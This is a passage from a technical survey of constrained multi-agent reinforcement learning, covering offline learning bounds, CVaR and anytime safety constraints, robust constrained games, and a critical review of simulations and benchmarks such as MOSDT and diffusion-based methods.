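The method gives each record in the log the weight w = d(s, a)/μ(s, a), where d(s, a) is the occupancy measure of a new policy and μ(s, a) is the frequency of the same state and action in the log. For instance, if a transmitter sent in 20% of the logged slots and the new policy would send in 40%, the records of sending get a weight of 2 and the others 0.75. The weighted average cost over the log then estimates the new policy's expected cost.

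The learner looks for the weights with the highest average reward. The weights must correspond to an occupancy measure that some policy can produce, and the weighted cost must meet the limit. Both conditions include a small tolerance for sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. A primal-dual loop attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each condition, and the learner then averages the weights from all K rounds and converts the result into a policy. Averaging is valid here because a single decision-maker's occupancy measures form a convex set.

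With high probability, the shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit are each at most about

6LB√(2ℓ) / ((1 − γ)√n),

plus a term of order 1/√K. B is the largest weight allowed, ℓ is the logarithm of the number of candidate functions divided by the permitted failure probability, and L measures how quickly the reward or cost changes with the occupancy measure. With L = 1, B = 5, ℓ = 20 and γ = 0.9, keeping each error below 0.1 requires 360 million records. Here the discount weights add up to 1, so the error is in an average per step. In terms of discounted totals, it is larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

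The log needs to cover only a policy that is optimal among those that meet the limit. By the paper's own comparison, earlier methods had errors of order 1/((1 − γ)²√n) or worse, and those with guarantees for large state spaces required logs that cover every policy. With a safety constraint, covering every policy would mean recording every dangerous action in every state. At γ = 0.99, removing one factor of 1/(1 − γ) reduces the error bound a hundredfold for the same number of records, or reduces the number of records needed for the same bound ten-thousandfold.

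The bound still allows the constraint to be violated. Lowering the constraint's limit beforehand prevents this, as in one-shot games, but the recorded data must then cover a good policy that satisfies the lowered limit.

### Several players with limits on expected cost

The theorems above cover either several players without cost limits or one decision-maker with them. The following argument combines these results to address several players with cost limits, but none of the papers proves it as a theorem.

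Unilateral coverage remains necessary in the worst case, because unconstrained games are a special case of constrained ones. A deviation counts against an equilibrium only if it satisfies the deviating player's constraints, so the data must also be sufficient to estimate whether deviations satisfy them, in addition to the rewards they earn.

Suppose each transmitter may send at most 40% of the time. When both send at once, they disturb a neighbouring network by an amount between 0 and 1, with an unknown average of c. If they send independently with probabilities p and q, the expected disturbance is c·pq, which the first transmitter must keep at or below 0.1. The conditions under which a message gets through are known, so the reward of any deviation can be calculated. But an operator has always made the transmitters take turns, so their log of several million slots contains none in which both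 send, and it cannot be used to estimate c.

As in the earlier game with a playerwise collision limit, the second transmitter does best by sending with probability 0.4. The first should then send with the lower of 0.25/c and 0.4. If c is 1, the only equilibrium is (0.25, 0.4), and if c is 0, it is (0.4, 0.4). The log is the same in both cases, so more records of the same kind wouldn't help. Sending with probability 0.25 is safe, but if c is 0, the first transmitter gives up a success rate of 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. If it sends with probability 0.4 and c is 1, the expected disturbance is 0.16, which is over the limit.

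The learner therefore has to be pessimistic about costs in two ways. To ensure feasibility, the learned policy should meet every limit even at the highest costs that fit the log. It should also be tested against every deviation that would be feasible at the lowest costs that fit the log, because leaving out an allowed deviation could make a bad policy look like an equilibrium. If the log has no record of both players sending, the policy (0.25, 0.4) passes the first test, and the second shows a possible gain of 0.09 from deviating.

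Only about 740 recorded slots in which both transmitters send are needed to fix this, since by Hoeffding's inequality that is enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If c is really 0.8, the first transmitter should send with probability 0.3125. Adding 0.05 to the estimate as a precaution keeps this probability between 0.278 and 0.3125, so the transmitter stays within the limit and its success rate falls by at most 0.021.

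Collecting these records need not break the limit, because the limit applies to an expected cost. If the operator lets both transmitters send in 5% of slots, the expected disturbance is at most 0.05, and it takes about 15,000 slots to collect 740 in which both send. Ruling out deviations far above a limit takes even fewer records because a rough estimate is enough, as it was for the clearly worse deviations in the example of Zhang and colleagues.

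In general, the learner also needs the strong Slater condition, which says that a player can always get its expected cost below its limit by some margin ζ > 0. Errors in the estimated costs have the same effect as small changes in the limits, and the margin bounds how much these changes affect the player's best reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and H, raising the limit by e increases the best reward by at most eH/ζ, because the best reward is a concave function of the limit.

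This suggests that a log is sufficient if it records costs alongside rewards and covers an equilibrium of a stricter game and all unilateral deviations from it. The stricter game lowers every limit by slightly more than the error in the estimated costs. Its equilibrium passes the feasibility test under the original limits, and the possible gain is small because those limits allow each player only slightly better deviations than the lowered ones. A learner that searches all feasible candidates for the policy whose possible gain is smallest must therefore find one at least as good. For a fixed game and a fixed quality of coverage, the gain should shrink as 1/√n, with an additional factor of about H/ζ for the constraints, but the search could take exponentially long.

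For correlated equilibria, the learner would also have to check more deviations. Zhang and colleagues consider only deterministic changes to a player's instructions, which isn't enough under expectation constraints.

KL regularisation wouldn't remove the need for cost data either. If both transmitters sometimes send under the reference policy and randomise independently, they will sometimes send together, so the log has to include that case. The KL term keeps the players near the reference policy, but they may still exceed the limit if the reference is close to it.

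## What a limit on the average leaves unprotected

A limit on expected cost restricts the average over all the ways a game might go, but not how the cost is spread among them. Take the two-by-two game from the section on Lagrange multipliers, where each player earns 3 if both choose action 1 and 4, at a cost of 1, if both choose action 2. Suppose they play 100 rounds and their expected total cost may be at most 10. If the players share a random draw, they can use the whole allowance in two ways:

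- In every round, a new draw tells both to choose 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to choose 1.
- A single draw before the first round tells both, with probability 0.1, to choose 2 in all 100 rounds, and otherwise to choose 1 throughout.

Both policies earn each player 310 on average, the most that the limit allows. With new draws, fewer than one run in a thousand costs more than 20, but with a single draw, one run in ten costs 100, which is ten times the limit.

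If costs can't be negative, the limit gives some protection, because by Markov's inequality the total reaches k times the limit with probability at most 1/k. The single draw attains this bound for k = 10. But both players choose 2 with probability 0.1 in every round under either policy, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure, and no limit on a sum of expected per-round costs can permit one and exclude the other.

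### Limiting the worst cases with CVaR

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost in the worst 1 − β fraction of cases. At β = 0.9, it is 100 for the single draw and between 15 and 16 for new draws, so a CVaR limit of 20 excludes the single draw and permits new draws. The limit still allows some bad runs, because the players could choose 2 for a whole run if they did so in only one run in fifty.

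Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, made this measure practical to optimise. For a random cost Z, their formula is

CVaR(Z) = min over α of { α + E[max(0, Z − α)] / (1 − β) }.

Suppose Z is 0 with probability 0.80, 10 with probability 0.15 and 50 with probability 0.05, so its mean is 4. At β = 0.9, the expression in braces takes these values:

| α | Expected excess over α | Value |
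|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 3 | 35 |
| 10 | 2 | 30 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 35 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

The minimum is 30, at α = 10. This α is the value-at-risk, the smallest cost that at least 90% of cases don't exceed. Averaging the worst tenth directly also gives 30, because it consists of the 5% of cases that cost 50 and another 5% that cost 10. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev, 2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of the value-at-risk and the losses beyond it. Here the weights are equal. Averaging every case that costs 10 or more would give only 20. This difference matters when calculating CVaR from a finite set of records, which *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers.

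CVaR is at most κ exactly when some α satisfies

E[ α + max(0, Z − α)/(1 − β) ] ≤ κ.

This is an expectation constraint with one extra variable, α, which the player chooses along with its policy. In the one-shot games of Huang and Hu, α can be one more coefficient, and the constraint remains convex if the loss is convex in the player's decision. Their portfolio simulation uses a limit of this kind. At β = 0.9, however, the formula multiplies any excess over α by 10, so their worst-case bound may require more than 100 times as many records.

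When players randomise over actions, the policies that satisfy a CVaR limit may not form a convex set, so Altman and Shwartz's existence proof doesn't apply. Suppose the limit is 5. One policy always costs 5, and another costs 10 in 5% of cases and nothing otherwise. Each has a CVaR of 5, but a fair coin toss between them has a CVaR of 6.25, because the worst 10% of cases then consists of 2.5% at a cost of 10 and 7.5% at a cost of 5. Fixing α in advance restores convexity but excludes some acceptable policies, since α = 5 admits only the first of these two and α = 0 only the second.

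In a sequential game, the excess over α also depends on the total cost of the whole run, so players need to include the cost so far in the state. In the 100-round game, this running total can take up to 101 values.

### What a discounted sum implies about unsafe states

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, study players who have their own objectives but must jointly keep a system safe. Their motivating case is a group of buildings that manage their own energy use and share a grid connection with a voltage limit. A function C(x) is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. The usual primal-dual method subtracts λC(x) from each player's reward. If it settles down, the policy satisfies

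(1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(xₜ) ] ≤ 0.

The constraint limits the average of C over the states the players visit, with earlier visits weighted more heavily. At γ = 0.95, the first 20 steps carry about 64% of the weight.

Such an average is a poor measure of how often the system is unsafe, because very safe states offset unsafe ones. If C can be as low as −1, the system may spend up to 91% of its weighted time at C = 0.1, as long as it spends the other 9% at −1.

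Tabas and colleagues keep the algorithm and change the penalty. One version replaces C(x) with

1[C(x) ≥ α] − δ,

where the first term is 1 if C(x) is at least α and 0 otherwise. The discounted constraint then says that a visited state has C ≥ α with probability at most δ. With α = δ = 0.1, the 91% becomes 10%. The other version uses max(0, C(x) − α) − δ, which limits the CVaR of C over visited states to α + δ/(1 − β). (With α = 0, the first term is the per-step form of the total excess in the section on regret.) Tabas and colleagues set α in advance, using the value-at-risk from a trial run, so both versions remain linear in the occupancy measure.

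For the same reason, the single draw and the new draws are equivalent under either version. Both versions limit the probability that a randomly chosen visit is unsafe, not the probability that a run contains an unsafe visit. If each of 20 steps is independently unsafe with probability 0.1, 88% of runs contain at least one unsafe step. If instead 10% of runs are unsafe at every step and the rest are safe throughout, the average is the same, but only 10% of runs contain an unsafe step. Limiting the harm in a single run requires using the run's total as the cost, which again requires the larger state.

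The new penalties also don't stop the primal-dual loop from alternating between policies, as it did in the two-by-two game.

### Limits that hold at every moment

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) requires a safety margin h(x) to be at least zero in every state the players visit, instead of limiting an average.

Some states satisfy the constraint now but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a car moves 4 metres per step and can reduce that by 1 metre each step. Even if it brakes at once, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so it will hit a wall 5 metres away. The players therefore have to stay within a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which some policy can keep them safe forever.

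To find such a set, Li and Azizan give each joint policy a safety value,

V(x) = γₕ min{ h(x), V(x′) },

where x′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor below 1. V(x) is non-negative exactly when the policy never violates the limit from x onwards. Players improve their safety policies one at a time, so five players with ten actions each compare 50 actions per state instead of 100,000 joint actions. Each player also has a second policy for earning reward. Inside the safe set, it may choose only actions that keep the next state's safety value non-negative, given the others' actions. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy.

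Li and Azizan prove that this procedure converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can raise the reward by changing policy while keeping the system inside the set. The proof is sound for finite games where all players have the same reward and can evaluate policies exactly, but it doesn't cover players with conflicting objectives. The theorem doesn't apply to the deep-learning version, which replaces the exact action sets with a Lagrange multiplier and learned estimates.

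Improving one player at a time can also miss safe states. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both keep right, they pass with a margin of 1; if both keep left, they scrape a wall (−1); and if they choose different sides, they crash (−5). When both start by keeping left, neither can improve safety by switching alone, so the procedure classifies the meeting as unsafe even though both could safely keep right. Li and Azizan acknowledge that the set they find depends on the starting policy and the order of updates.

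Their theory extends to random transitions if the limit must hold with probability 1. This requirement is demanding because a one-in-a-million chance of violation that no action can remove counts the same as certain violation. If every state carries such a chance, the safe set is empty and the players only maximise safety.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) instead requires that a single decision-maker's accumulated cost never exceed its budget. The best policy must then track the cost so far, and even finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard in general. The difficulty is related to the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable items that fit in a bag. That problem is hard, but it becomes easy if the items need to fit only on average, because the chooser can then take an item with, for example, probability one half.

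*Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2025) extends these limits to Markov games, where finding any feasible policy is NP-hard even in two-player zero-sum games. The polynomial time in the title applies to approximate solutions. For one decision-maker, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also by McMahan, gives an efficient method for a broad class of limits, including limits on expectations, limits on probabilities and limits that must hold at every moment. The method loses no reward but may exceed the limits by a small ε.

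### Limits that hold for every plausible model

A policy may also break its limit because the players have the wrong transition probabilities. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of possible models, and its robust and feasible Nash equilibrium accounts for the worst model in the set for both rewards and cost limits. Costs are still expectations within each model, so this approach addresses wrong estimates but not unlucky runs.

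The worst model for the reward may not be the worst for the cost, which causes trouble even with one player. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, give a two-state example. In terms of cost, a player earns 1 in each period it spends at a site, and the limit applies to that same quantity, its expected time there. At the site, it can stay or try to leave. An attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the player returns after one period away. With γ = 0.5, staying forever gives a total of 2. Let the limit be 17/9, or about 1.89. (The parameters that Ma and colleagues print imply a limit that no policy can meet.)

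The limit is hardest to meet in the model where attempts to leave rarely succeed, so the player must try to leave with probability 8/17, or about 0.47. This policy earns its lowest reward, 1.70, in the model where attempts often succeed. The dual value is 1.73, so moving the constraint into the objective with a multiplier leaves a duality gap of about 0.03.

Tossing a coin at the start to decide whether to always try to leave or never try would earn 1.73 and stay within the limit. If the model were known, some stationary policy would have the same occupancy measure as this coin toss. But that policy tries to leave with probability 0.47 if attempts succeed a quarter of the time and 0.42 if they succeed three quarters of the time, so no single stationary policy matches the coin toss in both models.

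With several players, each may also have a different worst model. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) describes a robust game with n players as a game with 2n, in which each player has its own adversary choosing the transitions. Robust Nash equilibria exist in such games when there are no cost limits, but they are harder to compute than ordinary Nash equilibria. *Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) proves that computing them is PPAD-hard even in one-shot zero-sum games with uncertain rewards, whereas a linear programme solves these games when the rewards are known. The game may no longer be zero-sum once each player prepares for its own worst rewards.

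Chang and colleagues therefore describe the exact equilibrium as intractable and replace it with a computable upper bound. They use Kakutani's theorem to prove that this substitute problem has a solution, and they look for one by alternating robust dynamic programming with updates of the Lagrange multipliers. The method recovers an exact equilibrium when the bound equals the true value.

One way to get an upper bound is to use a single model as the worst case for both reward and cost. In the site example, this gives 1.89 instead of 1.70, because reward and cost are then equal and the player can earn up to the limit. The bound is exact when the same model is worst for both. For example, a transmitter might share its channel with another network that sends with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A probability of 0.3 causes the most collisions and the fewest successes, so the transmitter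 can plan for that value alone.

Even then, protecting against every model can greatly reduce performance. With a collision limit of 0.1, the transmitter may send only a third of the time. If the other network's rate is really 0.1, the transmitter succeeds with probability 0.3, although it could have sent in every slot and succeeded with probability 0.9 without breaking the limit.

### The case for plain averages

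Many costs matter only as a total over a long period. A network operator that pays a fee for each unit of cost has little reason to prefer new draws to the single draw if it runs the 100-round game 10,000 times. Its expected total is 100,000 in both cases, and even with single draws the standard deviation is only 3,000, or 3%. The same applies to energy when a battery is large enough to absorb the variation, and to throughput when users care about a month's traffic rather than a particular second. The long-run guarantee of Das and colleagues suits such costs, since limiting every run or every moment would reduce rewards without preventing any harm.

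A budget can also hold throughout play with some slack. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) studies players who repeatedly bid for a shared resource. A player entitled to bid in a fraction β of rounds may have bid at most

βt(1 + √(6 ln t / (βt)))

times by round t. For β = 0.1, this permits 26 bids in the first 100 rounds, where strict proportion would permit 10, but by round one million the slack is only about 3%. With this rule, the proposed bidding strategies still form an approximate equilibrium, with an error of order √(log T/T) after T rounds.

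Most of the theory also depends on using plain averages, since the linear programmes and convex sets in the existence proof need expected cost to be linear in the occupancy measure. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* uses a related property to replace a mixture of infinitely many policies with a single policy that produces the same distribution over histories. CVaR with a free α loses the convexity, and the site example shows that mixtures can stop corresponding to stationary policies when the model is uncertain.

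The choice need not be the same for every cost. If each player can recognise its dangerous actions without knowing what the others will do, the designer can remove those actions and limit energy or spending on average in the smaller game. That game is still an ordinary constrained Markov game, so the existence theorem applies if the strong Slater condition holds there. When the danger depends on a combination of actions, as it does for the two cars on the narrow road, removing actions from each player separately may also exclude safe combinations.

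## Simulations and benchmarks

Much of the evidence on how these methods perform comes from experiments, because worst-case bounds often require far more data than a particular game needs. A full test would give the players separate objectives, measure how much each player could still gain by a permitted deviation, and report how costs vary between episodes (single plays of the game), since an average can hide very bad episodes. None of the experiments below meets all three conditions.

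### Three investment accounts

Huang and Hu test their offline method on three investment accounts that trade four assets. Each account's manager sees five features, such as inflation and unemployment, but not the assets' returns. The manager's rule sets how much of each asset to buy and how much to sell, so it has eight outputs. Each output combines 21 basis functions: a constant, the five features, and their 15 squares and pairwise products. Together the three managers choose 504 coefficients.

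The three players have separate objectives, but their trades affect one another's prices. The more of an asset they buy in total, the more each pays, and the effect of selling is four times as strong. Budgets of 10, 40 and 2 also limit the accounts, but only through a penalty for overspending.

The expectation constraint limits the CVaR of each player's loss. This loss excludes the effect of trading on prices, so the constraint depends only on the player's own trades. Player 1 is a cautious investor that must gain at least 1 on average in the worst 5% of cases, so it can't meet its constraint by refusing to trade. Players 2 and 3 may lose up to 5 on average in their worst 20% of cases.

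Huang and Hu solve the game on simulated datasets of 10 to 2,000 records and test each solution on 10,000 new records. They compare the results with a reference solution from an online method that draws more than 200 million samples. The table shows CVaR minus the limit on the test records, so a positive number is a breach. (The last row is presumably the reference solution, since it follows the six training sizes.)

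| Training records | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −4.77 |
| 20 | −0.23 | −4.83 | −4.81 |
| 100 | −0.43 | −4.82 | −4.82 |
| 200 | −0.64 | −4.78 | −4.81 |
| 1,000 | −0.30 | −4.80 | −4.82 |
| 2,000 | −0.20 | −4.78 | −4.82 |
| Reference | −0.33 | −4.80 | −4.82 |

Only player 1's constraint is violated, and only with ten records, when its average gain in the worst 5% of test cases is about 0.6 instead of the required 1. Ten records give little information about the worst 5% of cases, because the CVaR computed from them is just the single worst loss. With 21 coefficients per output, a rule can also fit almost any pattern in ten records.

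The other two limits are far too loose to matter. A player that never traded would score −5, and players 2 and 3 score about −4.8, so they lose about 0.2 on average in their worst 20% of cases, while the limit allows 5. Player 1's limit doesn't bind at the reference solution either, so the players would trade in practically the same way without any limits. A limit of 0.1 for players 2 and 3 would have tested the constraints better.

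The experiment gives more support to the convergence result. The learned coefficients get steadily closer to the reference solution as the dataset grows, even though the largest dataset has only about four records per coefficient. But the conditions are favourable, because the simulated returns are quadratic functions of the features, plus noise, and the basis functions can represent any quadratic. Huang and Hu don't measure what a player could gain by deviating or show how much the results would vary with a different dataset of the same size.

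### Potential games and a hunt

Alatur and colleagues do measure gains from deviation, because their algorithm uses them to decide which player changes its policy next. In their first experiment, two players cross a four-by-four grid towards a target worth 10, and both want to maximise the sum of their rewards. An episode lasts six steps. Sharing a cell costs 1, except at the start and the target, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.1.

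Over 20 runs of the algorithm, the average gain from deviating fell to zero while the average cost rose from 0 to about 0.1. Under the resulting policy, the players collide once with probability 0.1 and otherwise do not collide. One solution of the dual problem has a collision in every episode, which is ten times the limit. Lagrange multipliers can therefore fail in a game with several states and steps, as they do in the two-by-two game.

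The second experiment has eight players with separate rewards. Each chooses one of four actions, and an action gives a higher reward when more players choose it. If more than four choose the same action in the safe state, the system moves to an unsafe state with much lower rewards. An episode has two steps and starts in either state with probability ½. The players incur a cost of 1 if the episode starts in the unsafe state and more than four of them choose the same action in the first step. Their limit on expected cost is 0.5.

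Over 50 runs, the average gains from deviating again fell to zero, and the average cost settled near 0.5. Alatur and colleagues report that without the cost limit, all players in the unsafe state would choose the action with the highest reward in the first step, but with the limit they split evenly between the top two.

However, the limit as described can't have this effect. A cost can arise only in the half of episodes that start in the unsafe state, and it is never more than 1, so the expected cost can't exceed 0.5 whatever the players do. The experiment must have differed from its description, perhaps by applying the limit only to episodes that start in the unsafe state.

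In both experiments the players know the transition probabilities. The results therefore show that taking turns works when each player can compute its best response, but they don't test the bounds on the number of samples.

Jordan and colleagues test their simultaneous method with players who learn from sampled episodes. In one game, factories choose between clean production, with a profit of 2, and dirty production, with a profit of 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, all of them pay a tax of 4 in the next round. Each clean choice also has a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per episode may be at most 12, which ensures a minimum total output. The limit is the same for two, four and eight factories, so two factories can each choose clean production six times per episode on average, but eight only 1.5 times.

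Without the limit, this game can have two very different equilibria. If everyone else is clean, a factory that turns dirty gains 2 now but pays 4 in the next round, so it prefers to stay clean when the episode is likely to continue. If another factory is dirty, everyone will pay the tax anyway, so turning dirty is better.

In the second game, producers supply up to four units each to an electricity grid with five levels of demand, and their expected total supply per episode may be at most 16. For both games, Jordan and colleagues plot the mean and standard deviation of the potential and the cost over independent runs. They conclude that the players reach a constrained Nash equilibrium, meeting the limit "approximately" in the first game and "on average" in the second. But they don't report how much a player could gain by deviating. When the potential levels off, learning has probably stalled,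 but a player may still be able to improve by changing its policy.

Das and colleagues illustrate their method with two hunters on a grid. Either can catch a hare alone, but they catch a stag only if both reach it at the same time. Each must also spend a given fraction of its time at a resting station, which is equivalent to a limit on the average time spent elsewhere. In the story that introduces the game, a hunter who goes after a hare leaves the other with nothing, so their interests partly conflict. However, the numerical results are for an identical-interest game, so they don't test the method on players with conflicting goals. The paper's guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it suits this constraint only if the hunters can postpone rest.

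### Deep learning since 2021

The potential-game algorithms store a separate probability for every action in every state. This is impossible for robots with continuous positions and speeds, so researchers use neural networks, to which most of the theorems don't apply.

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two algorithms that later work often uses as baselines. In MACPO, the players take turns updating their networks, each looking for the change that most increases the estimated reward, subject to estimated cost limits and a cap on how far its policy may move. MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the cost limits with Lagrange multipliers, which simplifies each update. The paper also introduced Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of simulated robots in which each player controls some of the joints.

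Later benchmarks added more tasks of this kind. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* suite sets speed limits, which its developers chose by experiment, for eight ways of dividing robots among players. It also includes a warehouse task with different kinds of robots and a task with limits on the joints of robotic hands. *Safe Multi Agent Robosuite* divides robot arms among players, who must lift, stack or insert objects while keeping out of marked areas.

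The Robosuite tasks are fully cooperative, and players who control parts of the same robot generally share its reward. Such tasks test whether players can coordinate with limited information, but not whether an algorithm can find an equilibrium between players with different goals.

Expected-cost limits also fit some robotic tasks badly. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* defines safety as zero violations, and reports that methods designed to limit average violations train unstably under this definition. The primal-dual loop may be one reason. If the limit is zero and costs can't be negative, no policy's expected cost can fall below the limit, so the loop can raise the Lagrange multiplier but never lower it.

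### MOSDT and its benchmark

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian learn by acting, which may be dangerous or expensive with real robots. *MOSDT* (Xia and Xu, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns from recorded data, along with MOSDB, a collection of datasets and a benchmark of 18 tasks. The tasks use simulated environments from MuJoCo, Safety Gym and Isaac Gym.

MOSDT builds on the decision transformer, a network that chooses actions by prediction. Given the episode so far and the total reward the user wants, it predicts the action that would follow in recorded episodes with such a reward. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed CDT, a version for a single decision-maker that lets the user adjust the balance between reward and safety after training.

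In MOSDT, each player has a "student" network that sees only that player's own observations. The students are identical copies, which reduces the number of parameters and makes training more stable. During training, a "teacher" network receives the sum of the features the students extract, so it has information about the whole system. The students learn to match both the recorded actions and the teacher's predictions. Only the students are needed after training, so each player can act on its own observations.

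MOSDT also converts the accumulated cost into a yes-or-no safety signal, which it combines with the desired reward. A yes-or-no signal is easy to learn but doesn't distinguish a small breach from a large one. It presumably ties the network to the limit used in training, unless the user relabels the data and retrains the network.

The slides for *MOSDT* list each method's total reward and accumulated cost on each task, and classify policies as safe or unsafe using a cost threshold of 25. MOSDT is safe on all 18 tasks and has the highest reward on 14 of them. Its competitors had the advantage of central controllers that could see all the players' observations. When it runs, MOSDT needs only 65% as many parameters as CDT.

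Xia and Xu tested the parts of the design by removing them one at a time:

- Without the teacher, some policies became unsafe and performance fell on 12 tasks.
- Without identical students, training became less stable, especially with three or more players. In the most extreme case, sharing parameters raised the reward 38-fold.
- The safety signal increased the reward on 14 tasks.

"Complete safety" in these results means that every reported cost is within the threshold, though individual episodes may still exceed it. The benchmark compares only rewards and costs, so it does not show whether a player could gain by deviating.

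Success also depends on what the data contain. For single decision-makers, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that requesting a high reward and a low cost doesn't reliably produce both when few episodes in the data achieved them together. To address this, it gives more weight to the better episodes in training and adds an explicit penalty for cost. MOSDT's safety signal may have the same problem, because it also relies on examples that are both safe and successful.

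### Diffusion models and the claim to be first

Xia and Xu describe MOSDT as the first algorithm for offline learning with several players and safety constraints, but *Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (Huang, 2024) had already proposed one. Its abstract claims better results than existing methods on the tasks of *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a suite of 38 ranging from robot control to driving. However, the paper reports no experiments and has only a sentence about redesigning them.

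Jianuo Huang posted the paper on 30 June 2024 and withdrew it on 29 September. MOSDT was therefore not the first algorithm proposed for this problem, though it may be the first with published results to support it. The withdrawn paper contains no new dataset, so it doesn't affect the claim that MOSDB is the first benchmark of its kind.

Jianuo Huang also co-authored a later paper that has a similar design and reports results, *Individual Control Barrier Functions-Guided Diffusion Model for Safe Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026). In it, a diffusion model turns random noise into a plausible sequence of future states, and another network infers the actions that lead from each state to the next.

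Each player has a barrier function h to make the sequences safer. It should be at least 0 in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. From a safe state, h at the next step should be at least a given multiple of its current value, so that a player can approach danger only gradually. Training penalises sequences that break these rules.

Guo and colleagues test the method on 13 datasets from earlier research. Nine come from tasks in which two or four players control the joints of a simulated robot that must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The other four come from a task in which players must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In every case, the players share one reward.

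Their scores divide the cost by the limit, so a value above 1 is a breach. Averaged over five training runs, the new method's cost stays between 0 and 0.80 on all 13 datasets, and it has the highest reward on nine. The two competing methods exceed the limit on nine and seven datasets. Some results from the robots' best datasets and the landmark task show the pattern:

| Dataset | MA-TD3BC: reward, cost | OMAR: reward, cost | New method: reward, cost |
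|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two players | 0.73, 2.39 | 0.34, 1.25 | 1.05, 0.44 |
| Ant, four players | 0.70, 1.95 | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.99, 0.64 |
| HalfCheetah, two players | 1.11, 2.14 | 0.81, 1.76 | 1.08, 0.66 |
| Landmarks, expert data | 1.08, 3.30 | 1.35, 5.50 | 1.11, 0.00 |
| Landmarks, random data | 0.23, 0.00 | 0.49, 1.50 | 0.56, 0.00 |

Neither competing method takes costs into account, which makes the comparison easier for the paper's method. MA-TD3BC largely imitates the recorded actions, and on the best robot datasets its cost is about twice the permitted level. This suggests that the recorded robots often broke the speed limit too, and that a safe learner has to avoid some of the behaviour that earned high rewards. On the random landmark data, MA-TD3BC has no collisions but earns less than half the reward of either other method, possibly because its players don't reach the landmarks.

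The new method still incurs costs on ten of the 13 datasets, so its learned barrier functions don't keep the players out of danger at every moment, whereas a correct one would in theory. Guo and colleagues leave certified safety to future work. They say they chose their tests because this problem lacks established benchmarks and safe baselines, but they don't compare their method with MOSDT or use MOSDB, although both had appeared at a conference in 2025.

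### Measuring deviations and using field data

The experiments differ in what they measure as well as in the games they use:

| Experiment | Players' objectives | Gains from deviating | How costs are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Hu, portfolios | Separate | Not measured | CVaR over 10,000 test records |
| Alatur and colleagues, grid | Shared | Measured | Average over 20 runs |
| Alatur and colleagues, congestion | Separate | Measured | Average over 50 runs |
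| Jordan and colleagues, both games | Separate | Not measured | Mean and standard deviation over runs |
| Xia and Xu, MOSDB | One total reward per task | Not measured | One accumulated cost per task |
| Guo and colleagues, 13 datasets | Shared | Not measured | Mean and standard deviation over five runs |

The standard deviations measure variation between training runs, each of which produces its own policy, so they don't show how much costs vary between episodes of the same policy. Reporting the share of episodes over the limit, or the CVaR of total cost per episode, would require no further training.

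Measuring gains from deviation is harder when the players use neural networks. An experimenter could freeze all the policies but one, retrain that player under its own cost limit, and see how much its reward improves. Training might miss the best deviation, so the measured gain would be only a lower bound on the possible gain, but a large one would prove that the players weren't close to an equilibrium. In cooperative tasks, the same test would show whether one player could improve the whole team's result.

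All of these results come from simulations. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues that applied safe multi-agent learning to real robots, which learned by acting. The portfolio game would be convenient for first testing offline methods on field data. Since trades don't change the recorded returns in Huang and Hu's model, historical market data could replace the simulated returns without anyone having to trade. This would show how well the learned rules perform on real returns, but it would not test the assumed effect of trading on prices.
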